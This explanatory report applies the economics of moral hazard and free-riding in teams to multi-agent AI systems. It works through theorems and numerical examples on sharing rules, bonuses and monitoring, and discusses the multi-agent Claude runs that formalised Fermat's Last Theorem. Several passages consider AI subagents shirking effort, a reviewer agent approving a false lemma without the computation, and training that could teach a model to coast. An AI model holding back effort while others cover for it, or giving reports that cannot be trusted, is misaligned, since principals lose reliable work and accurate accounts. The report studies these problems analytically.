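# Moral hazard in teams and free-riding among AI agents that work for one principal

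## What is moral hazard in teams, and where could it arise among AI agents?

Moral hazard in teams is a problem in the economics of organisations that arises when several workers produce one joint result, each can hold back some effort, and nobody can tell from the result who did. *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, a 1972 article by the economists Alchian and Demsetz, gives the standard example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. At the end of the day the truck's owner knows the total weight but can't tell from it how much each man contributed. If they loaded ten tonnes, both may have worked steadily, or one may have strained all day while the other kept his hands on the crate but barely lifted.

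Economists developed the idea of moral hazard in teams for human workers. It is now relevant to AI agents too, because firms have begun to give single tasks to teams of them, in one recent case a team of a thousand.

The owner of the truck is the *principal*, the person or firm that the work serves and that sets the rewards. The loaders are *agents*, who act for the principal. *Effort* is any burdensome input that an agent can hold back, including care and attention as well as physical work. When the principal cannot see how much effort an agent chooses, economists call that choice a *hidden action*. *Moral hazard* is the incentive this can give the agent to act against the interest of the principal or the team. *Free-riding*, or shirking, is the form moral hazard takes in teams, where a worker holds back effort because the others will bear most of the loss.

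Suppose each loader can work hard or coast. Working hard adds $40 to the fee, which the two men split equally. It also tires a man, which he dislikes as much as losing $30. If both work hard, each receives $40 and is $10 ahead after counting the fatigue. If only one works hard, each receives $20, which leaves the coaster $20 ahead and his partner $10 behind. If both coast, both end at zero. A loader therefore gains $10 by coasting whatever his partner does, so both coast, even though each would be $10 better off if both worked hard.

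That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only his own. In the notation of Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, each agent i takes an action aᵢ at a private cost vᵢ(aᵢ), and receives a payment sᵢ that depends only on the team's output x. A set of actions a* with output x* is an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every other action aᵢ open to that agent,

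sᵢ(x*) − vᵢ(aᵢ*) ≥ sᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(aᵢ),

where x′ is what the team would produce if agent i alone switched. The left side is the agent's pay minus the cost of its effort as things stand, and the right side is the same sum after a solitary change of mind. The agent's own action affects its pay only by way of the total. An agent that saves some effort therefore keeps the whole saving and, under an equal split, loses only its share of the missing output. Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that, under fairly general conditions, no rule for dividing exactly what the team earns gets round this.

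The loaders above could be partners with no boss. The lecture slides *Joint Production by Many Agents* describe a version closer to the case of AI agents, in which a principal first offers each agent a contract that ties its pay to total output. Each agent accepts or refuses, and those that accept choose their effort independently.

### When output does not split

Alchian and Demsetz reserved the term *team production* for joint work whose output cannot be separated into a sum of individual contributions. If two men supply inputs X₁ and X₂, their output Z cannot be written as a function of X₁ alone plus a function of X₂ alone. In calculus terms, the cross-derivative ∂²Z/∂X₁∂X₂ is not zero, so the amount that a little more input from one man adds to output depends on how much the other is putting in.

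Their example of work that fails the test is Z = aX₁² + bX₂². If a and b are 1 and the two men's inputs are 3 and 4, output is 25. Output falls by 9 without the first man and by 16 without the second. These amounts add up to 25, so each man has a separate product. If instead Z = X₁X₂ with the same inputs, output is 12, and it drops to zero if either man leaves. By the same reckoning, each man contributed 12, for a total of 24, twice what the team produced. Better measurement of the output would not help, since there are no separate products to measure.

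Hidden action can be a problem even when each worker's output is separable. If each loader carries his own sacks, output is a plain sum, but an owner who weighs only the full truck still can't tell how much each man loaded. In the $40 example, each hard worker added the same amount whatever his partner did, and both men still coasted. Free-riding requires only that pay depпends on the total. With separable work, the owner can easily fix this by putting a scale at the foot of the ramp and paying each man for his own sacks, but if a crate takes two men to lift, he has to watch the men themselves. Alchian and Demsetz's own remedy was a monitor who does the watching and keeps the profit.

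### A team of AI agents

In this report, an AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions, uses a tool such as a file editor or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or runs out of budget. In a common team design, one agent, the *orchestrator*, splits a task and hands the parts to others, the *subagents*. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes this arrangement in Anthropic's commercial programming tool Claude Code, where a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel.

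Each agent has its own context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time, so it has no access to what the others have read unless somebody passes it on. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams to networks of computers because every agent sees only part of the task, works at the same time as the others, coordinates by message, and can fail. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the parts and integrates the results, while in a decentralised team the agents pick tasks for themselves. The comparison also suggests an alternative to the economist's explanation that a poor result comes from an agent's incentives. When one machine lags, engineers call it a straggler and look for a fault.

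In one unusually well-documented deployment, a team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. The theorem says that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number of 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the agents wrote their version in August 2026 in a programming language called Lean. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), one researcher and dozens of agents took 11 days and used about six billion output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic counted 30,300 theorems proved along the way, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. The researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional instructions, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

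The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. That account contains no sign of shirking. Dozens of workers with separate memories and no adequate shared record will get in one another's way however hard they work, and much of what looks like slack in an AI team may be poor coordination of this kind.

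The project recovered when Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University and elsewhere. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that the obvious method, having several agents edit the same files, fails because their contributions depend on one another and nobody can divide the work cleanly. On the platform, every theorem is a separate item. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming others, even ones that are still open, and another agent can then prove one of the open theorems without loading the first. The computer checks each proof separately. Contributors earn credit for closing an open theorem and for proposing a statement that later proofs import.

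The platform partly separated the agents' work, like giving each worker in the truck example his own sacks. But the final theorem counts as proved only when every statement it rests on has a proof, so one missing lemma leaves the team with no theorem, just as one missing man left the crate on the ground. The principal can look up which agent proved a lemma but has no sensible way to decide what fraction of Fermat's Last Theorem to credit to it. Proving each item in isolation also led to duplication. Anthropic published Claude's own assessment in a companion document, which put verbatim copies of declarations found elsewhere at about a fifth of all lines in the proof files.

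Martin describes how Anthropic later repeated the exercise with a newer model and a simpler set-up. This team had one lead and 999 helpers. The lead's instructions were to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers' instructions were to expect work from the lead. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine without internet access, and kept its own branch of the code. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and merged finished work into one main branch, where a grader checked it. They started with 47 lemmas from the first proof and finished in 28.7 hours.

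Formal mathematics is close to the best case for a principal worried about shirking, because the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how confident the accompanying prose is. A team that writes a market analysis or a legal memo merges its members' work into one document, and no similar check exists for any of the parts.

### What an AI agent could hold back

A loader's effort is physical work that tires him. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents are the tokens it uses for reasoning, the tools it calls, and the checks it could run or skip. Some products have an effort setting. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* reports that this model at lower effort often matched or beat earlier models at their highest effort. That kind of effort is hardly hidden from the principal, who chooses the level and can count the tokens afterwards from the bill.

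The token bill doesn't show whether the agents worked carefully, and the Fermat run offers a small, clear example. Before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, on the last morning an agent acting as reviewer had passed a false lemma. A second agent found the counterexample by computing a case that the review had "argued instead of computed". No agent had yet built a proof on the lemma, so the mistake did little damage.

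This was not necessarily shirking. The reviewer may have judged the argument sufficient, as a human mathematician often would. Another false lemma was found that evening, and its reviewer had missed the error by mistakenly cancelling a map on the wrong side of an equation. A principal who saw only the two approvals could not have told the skipped computation from the honest mistake. Anthropic could, because it had the agents' written reasoning and reports, whereas the owner of a truck has no such record of his loaders' thoughts. How far the agents' records can be trusted is a separate question.

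A harder problem in applying the theory to AI agents is the term vᵢ(aᵢ), the private cost of effort. Without this cost, the inequality above gives no agent a reason to shirk. A loader bears his own fatigue, but the principal pays for the extra tokens a subagent uses. An AI agent could have something like a private cost if training penalized long answers, if it were told to finish quickly, or if checking another agent's work used up part of the token budget for its own task. A habit of brevity learned from human writing could affect the work in the same way, though it isn't a cost.

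### Training and running

These possible sources belong to two stages in the life of a model. During training, the developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model need not be aware of an incentive for it to have an effect at this stage. If coasting scores at least as well as working, training can produce a model that coasts. The strength of the incentive depends heavily on how the developer scores the work. When two loaders split a fee, each bears half the loss from his own idleness. Agents that each receive the whole team's score bear all of that loss, so their incentive to coast is probably weaker.

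An agent earns no wage, and its weights don't change during an ordinary run, so a bonus at the end of the job would not alter it. Text can still influence it, including its instructions, messages from other agents and the output of its tools. In the thousand-agent run, the surrounding software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going. Peng's remark about the Mazur theorem also acted through text, as would Prove2Me's credits for any agent that read about them. A model may respond to a described reward much as a person would, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about rewards, or it may ignore the description. Only experiments can settle which, and an experiment on how a finished model responds to its instructions is poor evidence of what a training reward would have taught it. The remedies also differ, because a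 principal who only rents a model can rewrite its instructions, but only the developer can change its training.

This leaves two questions about AI agents that work for one principal. The first is whether they shirk, meaning that they do less because other agents will make up the difference or share the loss. The second is whether the principal can trace an error in the joint result to the agent that caused it. Either problem can occur without the other. Agents that all work at full effort can still produce a merged report with an error that nobody can trace to any one of them, and an agent that shirks on a separately checked file can be identified from that file.

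## Why can a team that shares out all it earns not get efficient effort?

Under standard assumptions, Holmström's theorem shows that replacing the equal split with a more elaborate division would not stop the two loaders from coasting either. Examples include a bonus for a full truck, or a fine that one man pays the other after a poor day.

### The theorem

Border's notes assume a team of n > 1 members. Each member chooses an effort aᵢ ≥ 0 that the others cannot see. Output x depends only on these efforts, not on luck. It rises smoothly with each member's effort, at a rate that never increases as he works harder. The private cost of effort, vᵢ(aᵢ), also rises smoothly, at a rate that never falls. Members care only about their pay minus this cost, which makes them *risk-neutral*: an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth as much to them as a certain $50.

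The team's *surplus* is its output minus everyone's cost of effort. The *efficient* efforts a* are those that make the surplus as large as possible, and Border assumes that at a* every member does some work and the surplus is positive. A sharing rule pays member i an amount sᵢ(x), and it has *budget balance* if

s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x for every x.

Payments can be negative, so members may fine one another. Pay must add up to output for every x, including levels the team would never produce if everyone worked as planned, so the members can't agree to destroy the money or give it to an outsider when output is low.

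Holmström's theorem is that no sharing rule with budget balance makes a* a Nash equilibrium.

For smooth sharing rules the proof is short. A member works until one more unit of effort adds as much to his pay as it costs him:

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Here sᵢ′ is the slope of his share, the part of an extra dollar of output that he receives, and ∂x/∂aᵢ is what his extra effort adds to output. Efficiency requires that extra effort add as much to output as it costs, so that ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ). Both equations hold only if sᵢ′ = 1, which means every member must receive the whole of an extra dollar. But the shares add up to x, so their slopes add up to 1, and in a team of two or more they can't all equal 1.

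The difficulty comes from dividing money. It doesn't arise when AI agents each receive the whole team's score in training, because giving one agent the full score doesn't reduce what the others receive.

### What the team loses

Suppose output is the sum of the members' efforts and effort e costs a member e²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is e. Each unit of effort adds one unit of output, so efficiency requires each member to work at e = 1. A team of n members then produces n at a total cost of n/2, leaving a surplus of n/2.

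Under equal shares a member receives only 1/n of each unit he adds, so he stops at e = 1/n. The n members together produce n × 1/n = 1, whatever the size of the team. Their costs total n × 1/(2n²) = 1/(2n). The surplus is therefore 1 − 1/(2n).

| Members | Effort of each | Output | Surplus | Best possible surplus | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
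| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 50 | 2% |

Ten partners together produce no more than one person working alone. They are still somewhat better off in total, because ten people who each do a tenth of the work tire less than one who does all of it. Unequal fixed shares would not raise output, because each member's effort would equal his share and the shares would still add up to 1. They would only raise the total cost of effort.

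The theorem establishes only that some surplus is lost, and the 19% figure depends on this cost function. If effort cost e⁴/4 instead, so that the cost climbed steeply only near full effort, ten members with equal shares would reach about 60% of the best surplus.

### Rules that jump

Border labels the short argument a "fake proof" because it covers only rules that have a slope at the efficient output x*, and many real pay schemes jump at a target. The two partners in the example could agree to split the output equally if it reaches 2 and give it all to partner 1 if it falls short. Partner 2 will then work fully, since full effort leaves her 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 ahead and anything less leaves her with no pay. But partner 1 now wants to miss the target, because by working slightly less than 1 he collects almost 2 instead of 1.

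Border's general proof shows that every balanced rule runs into trouble of this kind. Suppose some balanced rule did make a* an equilibrium, and consider a small shortfall ε. Output varies continuously with effort, so any member j could have caused exactly this shortfall alone, by cutting his effort from aⱼ* to some lower level aⱼ(ε). Pay depends only on the total, so it has to be the same whoever was responsible. To deter member j, the shortfall must cost him at least as much pay as the lower effort saves him:

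sⱼ(x*) − sⱼ(x* − ε) ≥ vⱼ(aⱼ*) − vⱼ(aⱼ(ε)).

This must hold for all n members at once. Adding up the n inequalities gives the team's total loss of pay on the left, and by budget balance that loss is exactly ε. So

ε ≥ the sum, over all members, of what each would have saved by causing the shortfall alone.

At the efficient point, a member's marginal cost equals his marginal product. Cutting output by a small ε therefore saves him about ε in effort, and the savings for all n members add up to about nε. Dividing by ε and letting it shrink to zero leaves 1 ≥ n, which is false for any team. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole, 1993) gives a compact version of this argument.

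In the example with two partners, a partner who cuts his effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095. Deterring both partners from doing this takes a combined pay cut of 0.19, but when one of them does it, output falls by only 0.10, so a team that shares out all it earns can cut total pay by only 0.10. With ten partners, the pay cuts would have to total 0.95 for the same 0.10 drop in output.

The same reasoning, applied to small increases in effort as well as small cuts, shows that if both partners work at all, their efforts must add up to exactly 1 under any balanced rule. So unless they randomise, two partners can get no more from any such rule than the 75% they get from an equal split.

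Larger teams can do better than the equal split, because the proof of that limit assumes that every member works. A member whose efficient effort is zero can't slack. Stole points out that such a member can take the money after a shortfall, as an outside principal might. Ten partners could even choose one member to do no work and promise him the whole output whenever it fell below 9. The other nine would then work fully, for a surplus of 4.5, compared with 0.95 under equal shares.

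### When the total shows who slacked

The proof depends on the partners being unable to tell from the fee who coasted. When one loader coasted, the fee was $40 whichever man it was. Suppose the second man is slightly stronger and adds $41 instead of $40. If both work, the fee is $81. If only the first man coasts, it is $41, and if only the second does, it is $40. The partners can therefore agree that a lone coaster gets nothing and his partner takes the whole fee. Each man then does better by working, whatever the other does, and the budget always balances.

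Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, proved that this is typical of partnerships in which each member has a finite number of possible actions. Unless two different lapses produce exactly the same total, the partners can work out who was responsible. They only need to clear one member, who can then collect fines from the rest. But the scheme is fragile, because the loaders would need to know to the dollar what each man adds, and if a wet afternoon reduced their earnings by a dollar, they would blame the wrong man.

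Legros and Matthews also found the exact condition for full efficiency. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, restates it for the case where any member could have caused any given shortfall. In that case, some balanced rule works if the missing output is always at least as large as the members' combined savings. This is the summed inequality from the proof above, applied to large shortfalls as well as small ones. Smooth partnerships don't meet this condition near the efficient point.

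A team that shares out all it earns can get efficient effort when every part of the work is essential, as was somewhat the case with the Fermat proof. Suppose that output is n times the *smallest* effort in the team, with the same effort cost of e²/2. If everyone is working equally hard, a member who cuts his effort by one unit lowers output by n units, and so loses a full unit of pay under equal shares. Everyone working at 1 is then an equilibrium. But the team now has a coordination problem instead of a free-riding problem, because everyone working at 0.5 is also an equilibrium, and so is everyone doing nothing, since nobody gains by working harder than the member who works least.

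Luck makes output less reliable evidence of effort, but not always useless. *Roy Radner and incentive theory* (Maskin, 2001) compares two partnerships of two people in which working costs each partner 3. In one, output is either 12 or 0, and the chance of 12 is 2/3 if both work, 1/3 if one does and zero if neither does. Each partner's work adds 1/3 to the chance of 12, so he will work only if he receives at least 9 more when output is 12 than when it is 0. For both to work, they must together receive at least 18 more when output is 12, but they have only 12 to divide.

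In Maskin's other partnership, output can be 12, 8 or 0. If both partners work, the probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 respectively. Output is never 8 if only partner 1 shirks, and never 12 if only partner 2 shirks. The partners can therefore agree that partner 1 receives all the output when it is 8 and partner 2 receives it all when it is 12. If the other works, each partner expects to receive 4 for working, or 1 after the cost of effort, and nothing for shirking.

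So partners can still put in efficient effort when output depends partly on luck, if one partner's slacking changes the odds of each level of output in a different pattern from the other's. Legros and Matsushima (1991) established the necessary and sufficient condition for efficiency when output is random. They also found that when partners can lose only a limited amount, the average limit matters but not how it varies between partners. Maskin reports that if two risk-neutral partners have m₁ and m₂ possible levels of effort, m₁ + m₂ − 1 possible levels of output are almost always enough for efficiency. Two partners who can each either work or shirk therefore need three.

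Several measures of output can serve the same purpose. The discussion paper *Joint Production in Teams* considers output with m dimensions, as if the truck's owner recorded volume and breakages as well as weight. An efficient balanced rule almost always exists if m is larger than the total number of dimensions in the members' choices divided by n − 1. Ten members who each make a single choice of effort need two measures, while two such members need three. A principal who receives a program along with its test results and running times has more measures than that. But to write the rule, he would have to know how each agent's effort affects each measure, which nobody knows for most joint work.

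Direct observation of one partner can replace this inference. Miller considers a team of three or more in which one partner, A, sees the effort of another, B, and nobody sees anyone else's effort. A reports on B before the team learns its output. If output falls short and A has reported B for slacking, B gets nothing. If output falls short and A has not, the remaining partners get nothing and B collects most of what they forfeit. B cannot profit by causing a shortfall himself, because A would see and report him. A receives only a small payment after any shortfall, so he has no reason to slack either. The scheme achieves full efficiency with a balanced budget and without large fines, though Miller concedes that partners could defeat it if they can bribe one another.

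### Randomising on purpose

When effort varies continuously and nobody can see it, partners can still create evidence of shirking by randomising their own effort slightly. Legros and Matthews proved that this lets a large class of partnerships, including those whose output varies smoothly with effort, get close to full efficiency.

Stole works it out for two partners with the same output and costs as before, who can each choose any effort from 0 to 2. Partner 2 always works at 1, the efficient level. Partner 1 usually does too, but with a small probability δ he does nothing, and with the same probability he works at 2. If output x is between 1 and 3, partner 1 receives (x − 1)²/2 and partner 2 receives the rest. While partner 2 works at 1, this payment exactly covers partner 1's cost at any effort, so he is willing to randomise. If output falls outside that range, partner 2 gives up her share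 and pays partner 1 a fine F.

Partner 2 now has good reason to stay at 1. If she does slightly less on a day when her partner does nothing, output drops below 1, which he could not have caused alone, and she pays the fine. She also pays it if she does slightly more on a day when he works at 2, because output then goes above 3. The expected surplus is 1 − δ, out of a possible 1.

As the partners aim closer to full efficiency, the revealing days become rarer and the fine F has to be larger. By Stole's formula, F must be at least (1 − 2δ + 3δ²) / (2δ(2 − δ)). To reach 90% of the best surplus, the fine must be about 2.2, slightly more than the team's whole output on a normal day. For 99% it must be about 25, and for 99.9% about 250. Partner 2 never pays the fine if both keep to the plan, but she must be able to pay it, so the partners' wealth limits how close they can get to full efficiency.

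Stole also finds the behaviour "unnatural", and it is hard to picture a law partner idling at random to keep another partner honest. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, suggests a device that privately tells each partner what to do. An orchestrator could easily send such instructions to its subagents, but subagents that own nothing can't pay a fine.

### Partners who dislike risk

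In most economic models of hidden action, a worker's dislike of risk makes efficient incentives harder to provide. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that it can make them easier to provide in a partnership.

Suppose that ten partners have a target of $1,000 and each has $500 of his own to lose. Under Rasmusen's "massacre" contract, they split the output equally if they meet the target. If they miss it, they draw lots, and nine partners pay $500 each to the tenth, who also receives all the output. If output is $990, the winner receives $5,490 and the other nine lose $4,500 in total. Net payments equal the $990 of output, so the budget balances.

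The draw is worth $99 to each partner on average, $1 less than his normal share. A risk-neutral partner would slack if it saved him effort worth more than $1. A risk-averse partner would much rather have $100 for certain than enter a draw with a nine-in-ten chance of losing $500. Every partner can therefore expect to suffer from a shortfall even though no money leaves the team. This would be impossible if satisfaction rose in proportion to money.

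Rasmusen proved that a balanced contract can achieve efficiency if the partners are sufficiently risk-averse or have enough to lose. Whenever any balanced contract works, so does the "massacre" contract, in which every partner but one, chosen at random, pays and that one collects the proceeds. This is because it is the riskiest gamble with a given average and limit on losses. A milder "scapegoat" contract, in which one random partner pays and the others share the proceeds, also works in some cases.

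The draw must also be automatic, because after a poor result all ten partners would prefer to cancel it and split the money. Even then, the contract doesn't rule out worse equilibria, since a partner who expects a colleague to slack may as well slack too.

Most importantly, output must not depend on luck, or the partners will ruin nine of their own members after an unlucky week. *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter (Rasmusen, 2005), makes the more general point that schemes with a sharp target work because even a small lapse is certain to make the team miss it. If output is noisy, or the members are unsure where the target lies, a small lapse only makes a miss slightly more likely, and free-riding returns.

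### Partners who meet again

Holmström's theorem covers a single round of work. If the same partners work together every day, they can punish a shortfall by working less afterwards, without any fines. In the running example, two partners with equal shares could agree to work at 1 each day and to return to 1/2 for good if output ever falls below 2. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1/2 a day to each partner. A partner who breaks it does best by working at 1/2, and gets 5/8 that day and 3/8 on every later day. He gains 1/8 once and then loses 1/8 a day, so he will keep to the agreement if he values each day at least half as much as the day before. The same threshold applies to a team of any size.

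Nobody needs to know who cheated, and the budget balances every day. But the agreement fails if the partners know which day will be their last. On that day nobody would have a future to protect, so everyone would slack. Expecting this, they would also slack the day before, and so on back to the first day. A subagent that starts up for one task and remembers nothing afterwards is in the same position as a partner on the last day.

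Luck is again the main difficulty, because one unlucky day would end the cooperation for good. In *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, Radner (1986) showed that partners who see only a noisy output can sustain efficient effort if they work together forever and care only about their long-run average payoff. Over a long enough record, luck averages out and persistent slacking becomes visible. The partners can wait for this evidence and punish one another for a while without lowering their payoffs, because no finite stretch of time affects a long-run average.

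That degree of patience is essential. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes two partners whose joint project succeeds each period with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, up to 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and effort a costs qa². When q is 2.8, each partner gets about 0.27 if they play once and could get 0.36 if both worked efficiently. If they discount the future even very slightly, their average payoff in any equilibrium of the repeated game is at most 0.30.

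After a failure, neither partner knows whether the other slacked, so any punishment has to hurt both. Failures also happen when both work efficiently, so the partners are repeatedly punished for bad luck. Greater patience doesn't reduce this loss, because the expected punishment must outweigh what a partner would gain from a day's slacking. They do best by each working at 0.5, which is more than the efficient level of 0.36. Success is certain at that level, so a failure proves that somebody slacked.

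Better use of information narrows the gap. In a version of the same game with a limited set of effort levels, *Private Strategy and Efficiency* describes an equilibrium in which each partner's behaviour depends on his own past effort as well as past results. Both partners do better than in the best symmetric equilibrium based on results alone. Maskin notes that a repeated partnership can also get close to efficiency if the partners are very patient and there are enough possible levels of output. As in a single round, the extra levels help by letting the team punish one partner and reward the other.

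## What can a single principal do that partners cannot, and what does it cost?

Partners who share out everything they earn can't cut their combined pay enough to deter every member from slacking. Holmström's solution was to add a *budget breaker*, someone who does none of the work and can withhold money from the team. A principal suits this role because he is usually already the *residual claimant*, the person who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else.

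### The group bonus

In the running example with ten members, output is the sum of their efforts, and full effort costs each member 0.5. The principal sets an output target of 10, which the team reaches if everyone works fully. If it does, each member receives 0.6 and the principal keeps the remaining 4. If output falls short by any amount, the members receive nothing and the principal keeps all the output.

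Suppose nine members work fully. If the tenth does too, he ends up 0.1 ahead, but if he slacks, he loses the 0.6 in pay and saves at most 0.5 in effort. So he works, and so does everyone else. The team reaches its full surplus of 5, compared with 0.95 under an equal split among partners. But if output falls short by even 0.01, the members together lose 6 in pay, while partners would lose only the missing 0.01.

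The principal needs to see only the team's total output. Because he never has to collect a fine, the bonus works even for members who own nothing. *Joint Production by Many Agents* gives a version in which the bonuses add up to the whole target output, so the principal earns anything only when the team misses the target.

The bonus also allows an equilibrium in which everyone shirks. If nine members do nothing, the tenth would have to produce all 10 units himself, at a cost of 50, to earn his 0.6. Some free-riding can also persist when the team meets its target. If nine members work at 1.05 and the tenth at 0.55, output is still 10. The nine each end up about 0.05 ahead and the tenth about 0.45, and nobody gains by changing his effort alone.

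### When failure pays

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, objected that the scheme also creates a moral hazard for the principal. If one of the ten members stops working, output is 9 and the principal owes no bonuses, so he keeps 9 instead of 4. The member loses a bonus of 0.6 but saves 0.5 in effort, so a bribe between 0.1 and 5 would leave both him and the principal better off.

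The principal would gain even more from a tiny lapse. If he pays one member about 0.59 to work at 0.99, he collects 9.99 and keeps 9.4 after the bribe, while the other nine have worked for nothing. If they expect this, they won't work, and the equilibrium that justified the bonus is no longer credible. Eswaran and Kotwal thought this could explain why active supervision is more common than budget-breaking, even though supervision uses up resources.

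Gaynor replied in 1989 that a suitable incentive scheme could remove the principal's temptation. Defenders of the objection answered in 1992 that it still held and also questioned other assumptions behind the group bonus.

The running example suggests why the temptation is hard to remove. Suppose a rule forbids the principal from keeping more than 4. When output is 9, the other 5 must be paid out or destroyed. If the members receive it, their combined pay falls from 6 to 5, a drop equal to the missing output, and Holmström's theorem applies to them again. If a charity receives it, the charity has a reason to bribe a member. Destroying the money would work in principle, but once the team has missed its target, the principal and the members would all rather divide it.

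How much this temptation matters depends on the principal. A principal that will need the same team next month has less reason to give in, because doing so could damage its reputation. A developer that trains AI agents on a pass-or-fail score isn't tempted at all, because it keeps no money by withholding the score.

### Paying for a better chance of success

The group bonus also requires a target that full effort is certain to reach. In many projects, effort only improves the odds. Suppose a project needs two subtasks, each done by a different agent. A subtask succeeds with probability 0.9 if its agent works and 0.1 if he shirks, and working costs him 1. The principal sees only whether the whole project succeeds and can't fine the agents, so he can only promise each a bonus for success.

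If both agents work, the project succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If only one works, the probability is 0.09, and if neither does, it is 0.01. When his partner works, an agent's own effort therefore adds 0.72 to the chance of success. He will work if 0.72 times his bonus is at least 1, so the bonus must be about 1.39. In general, the smallest bonus that makes agent i work is

pᵢ = cᵢ / Δᵢ,

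where cᵢ is his cost of effort and Δᵢ is what that effort adds to the probability of success, given what the others do.

Each agent expects to receive 0.81 × 1.39, or 1.125, which leaves him 0.125 ahead. Economists call this excess a *rent*. The principal has to pay it because an agent who shirked while his partner worked would still collect the bonus 9% of the time.

It is now an equilibrium for both agents to work, but it is also an equilibrium for both to shirk. If one agent shirks, the other's effort raises the chance of success only from 0.01 to 0.09. At a bonus of 1.39, that increase is worth about 0.11 to the agent, which is less than the effort cost of 1.

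### Why identical agents may need unequal pay

To rule out joint shirking, the principal must make at least one agent willing to work even if the other shirks. That takes a bonus just above 1/0.08 = 12.5. The other agent can then expect the first to work and needs only 1.39. Equal bonuses would both have to be just above 12.5, because with anything lower the agents could still shirk together. So the cheapest contract pays two identical agents very different amounts for the same work.

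*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2004) established this result for a general model of teams. Full discrimination, in which no two agents receive the same reward, is necessary if and only if the project has increasing returns to scale, meaning that each agent's effort matters more when more of the others work. The paper also showed that negligible differences between agents can lead to large differences in reward.

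With three agents and three necessary subtasks, the bonuses in the example would be 125, about 13.9 and about 1.54. Each bonus is just large enough to make an agent work if it expects the better-paid agents to work and the lower-paid agents to shirk.

The result reverses if either subtask is enough for the project to succeed, as when two agents search separately for the same software bug. The success rate is then 0.19 if neither agent works, 0.91 if one does and 0.99 if both do. The second worker adds only 0.08, so getting both to work takes a bonus of 12.5 each. With that bonus, an agent has an even stronger incentive to work if its partner shirks, because its effort then adds 0.72, so the principal can pay both equally without creating an equilibrium in which both shirk.

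A principal may not need to pay as much to prevent joint shirking, because it leaves the agents worse off too. With bonuses of 1.39, each agent gains 0.125 if both work and about 0.014 if both shirk. In *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2014) let the principal choose the equilibrium and suggest it to the agents. They report that the best equilibrium in which no agent randomises withstands deviations by groups as well as by individuals.

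At the minimum bonus of 1/0.72, though, a suggestion alone may not be enough. An agent who is certain his partner will work is indifferent between working and shirking, so the slightest doubt makes him shirk. If the principal raises both bonuses to 2, an agent will work as long as he thinks his partner is at least 66% likely to work. Two bonuses of 2 cost much less than bonuses of 12.5 and 1.39.

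Letting one agent see the other's work is cheaper still. If agent 2 starts after agent 1 and can see whether agent 1 worked, a bonus just above 1.39 leads agent 2 to work if agent 1 did and shirk otherwise. Agent 1 knows that working will raise the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.81, so a bonus just above 1.25 is enough for agent 1, and joint shirking is no longer an equilibrium. Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial agency*, cite a general result that information among peers lowers the principal's costs when their efforts are complements and makes no difference when they are substitutes.

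### Letting one agent hire the other

If agent 2 can see agent 1's effort, the principal could also ask him to report it. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study this with an architect who draws up a plan and a builder who can judge from it how hard the architect worked. The principal pays the architect only if the project succeeds and the builder vouches for him. The builder's bonus doesn't depend on his report, so he has no reason to lie unless the architect bribes him. An architect who has shirked will offer a bribe, and the builder has no reason to refuse it.

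Keeping the reports secret would make such bribes harder to arrange. But if the principal can collude too, he will persuade the builder to report that the architect shirked, whether or not it is true, to avoid paying the architect's wage. This resembles Eswaran and Kotwal's objection, since in both cases the principal profits when someone appears to have shirked.

In Baliga and Sjöström's alternative, the principal pays one agent, a general contractor, who then hires the other. In the example with two necessary subtasks, the principal could promise the builder, as contractor, about 2.62 for success. The builder would pass on about 1.23 to an architect who had worked and keep 1.39, just enough to make him work too.

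The builder is the better contractor when the architect's effort is relatively cheap to motivate. When the architect's effort is costly to motivate and the two efforts are complements, the architect may be the better choice, because a good plan makes the builder more productive and so reduces the bonus the builder needs. A principal who scores only an orchestrator and lets it judge its subagents uses much the same structure.

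For two necessary subtasks, the arrangements cost the principal the following amounts:

| Arrangement | Pay | Expected cost |
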